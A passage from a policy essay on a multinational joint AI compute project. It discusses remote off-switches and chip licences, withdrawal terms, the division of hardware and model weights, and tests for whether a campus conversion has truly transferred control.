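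In practice, the members' risks of error aren't independent. The UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence with the US and with one another, so one false report could convince four founders at once. If there were a 1% chance each year of an error misleading at least three members, the chance of a wrongful stop would be nearly 1.1%, about 17 times the figure in the table. The project could reduce that risk by requiring the three members to come from different alliances or regions.

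Dependence also weakens the protection against a seizure. If the host threatened all eight partners and they acted or held back together, the chance of a stop would be 50% at any threshold up to eight. With licences, a member that fails to answer counts as refusing, so technical faults could raise the 2%.

States might also stop the chips to win concessions. Aarne and Petrie worry about this, and one of their options is to let a licence from any one of several major states keep a chip running (the bottom row of the table). This prevents blackmail, but a host with a key could keep signing its own licences, so the option protects the partners only if the host has no key.

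Their plan for changing the rules on what chips may do is a better model for a campus. Every approving state would have to sign each new set of rules, which might expire after three months. If the states could not agree on a replacement, either one state or a majority could extend the old rules. A joint project could similarly let five of nine members keep approved work going but require seven to start a large training run. The campus could then keep serving customers while members argued about the next model.

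These rules don't remove the main political objection. Ansari points out that many states would refuse to give anyone the power to disable their chips remotely, and that nobody has designed a shared version in detail. For the US, the objection would apply to a $38 billion site on its own soil.

### If a member leaves

MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. It also leaves out the off-switches and divided weights that his main proposal includes, so negotiators would have to add all three.

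A notice period gives the partners little protection by itself. Urenco's members can leave on a year's notice, but in a year the example campus could complete 36 training runs of 10^27 FLOP. Large runs should therefore stop on the day the host gives notice of withdrawal, and the foreign staff and off-switches should stay in place until the campus is below the facility cap.

The host will almost certainly keep the land and buildings, so the clause should deal mainly with the chips. Suppose the US leaves two years after the project bought the example campus with new chips. With straight-line depreciation over five years, the servers and network would have a book value of $15.6 billion. If the other members hold 48%, as in MacAskill's plan, the US would owe them about $7.5 billion for the hardware.

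Some of that debt could be paid in chips. Under a cap of 900,000 H100 equivalents, the campus would have to give up about a quarter of its capacity, or roughly 122,000 chips. If those chips went to the other members with a proportionate share of the servers and network equipment, they would cover about $3.9 billion of the debt and leave $3.6 billion to pay in cash. The US should issue the export licences when it joins, because it would have little reason to issue them when it leaves.

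The weights need a different rule, since they can't be divided fairly once someone has taken a copy. For models that are safe to share, every member could keep the last version the project approved. More dangerous models should stay encrypted unless the usual six of nine agree, and the project should re-encrypt them so that the departing member's share of the key no longer works. Aarne and Petrie describe a better arrangement for future chips, in which a state could keep using a shared model privately and permanently but could not copy its weights.

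A member other than the host is easier to replace. It would give up its vote and its keys, and the project could buy out its share, paying over several years or in computing time. If its engineers have worked with the weights or training methods, the secrecy rules should bind them for longer than the treaty binds their government.

If the host keeps the chips and ignores the clause, the partners can immediately stop signing licences and making payments. They can also cut off its supply of new chips. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would deny advanced chips to states without a certified system of AI regulation. A cutoff would hurt because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while controlled nuclear goods have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

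But a supply ban takes time to work, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a country that later breaks the agreement. These controls would be even weaker against the US, where many of the suppliers are based.

The partners' last response is to abandon the limits on their own AI. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether that prospect would keep two rival blocs in an agreement. A bloc that breaks the agreement first improves its chance of winning the race to advanced AI, but brings back the risk of a catastrophe that harms both. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a perceived catastrophe risk of around 10% could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement, if each values victory only moderately more than the present balance of power and breaking the agreement first gives it at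 most a 75% chance of winning.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the present balance is worth 1 to the host, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. With a 75% chance of victory, breaking the agreement is worth 1.125 before counting the risk of catastrophe, so that risk must exceed 11% for staying in to be the better choice. If seizing the joint campus raised the host's chance of victory to 90%, the risk would have to exceed 26%. An off-switch could therefore help keep a host in the agreement even if it only delayed the host's use of the chips.

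The partners should agree on their emergency responses in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends detailed plans for emergencies such as stolen weights, threats of military action and internal power grabs. A joint project could add seizure by the host to that list and name an official in each capital who can order a stop without waiting for a cabinet meeting.

### When a conversion is complete

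Governments could announce a conversion as soon as the sale closes, even if control has not moved. The table applies six tests to two versions of the example campus. In the paper conversion, the joint project has bought the site but changed nothing else. In the real conversion, it has also taken over how the site is run.

| Test | What to check | Paper conversion | Real conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
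| Title registered | Land records, share registers and chip serial numbers | Pass | Pass |
| Operator answerable to the joint project | Who pays, instructs and can dismiss it | Fail: the AI company runs the site under its old lease | Pass: the project can replace the operator |
| Keys held by several states | Who can open the weights and approve large jobs | Fail: the company has every key | Partial pass: members share the keys to weights and job software, but chip licences need new hardware |
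| Foreign staff present | Shift rosters and surprise visits | Fail: partners get quarterly reports | Pass: staff from at least two other members work every shift |
| Stop tested | Power readings before and after | Fail: nobody has tried | Pass: members abroad have stopped each building in turn |
| No replacement campus under construction | Permits, satellite images and chip orders | Fail: the company is spending its proceeds on another 1 GW site | Pass: the company is keeping to the agreed total |

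The paper conversion passes only the test of title, which is the easiest to meet with money. The stop test is the most informative of the six because it checks the keys, the staff and whether the operator obeys, all at once. Members abroad should choose the time and keep it from the operator. They could test one building at a time to limit the disruption. In a building like the newest ones at Abilene, power use should fall from about 103 MW to a small fraction of that, and an hour's stop would cost about $280,000 in lost income. Foreign staff should watch the meters, because a report from the operator would be much weaker evidence.

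A successful test shows only that the switch works while the host cooperates. Members should repeat the test after every change of chips or control software, and treat the host's refusal as a warning that it may withdraw.

The last test has a precedent in Guéron's proposed ban on new national centres. It needs the longest follow-up because the fastest gigawatt site now planned should take about a year to build, so a campus that passes on the day of transfer could have a rival a year later. The project should check the host's own sites as well as the seller's, because a government that expects to lose control of one campus has a reason to build another.

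The purchase contract could tie the last part of the price to these tests. If the project held back 10%, up to $3.8 billion of the payment to the example campus's sellers would depend on the operator, staff and stop tests, which they can help to pass. The host is responsible for the keys and for any national replacement site, so its voting rights should begin only when the tests on those two points are complete.
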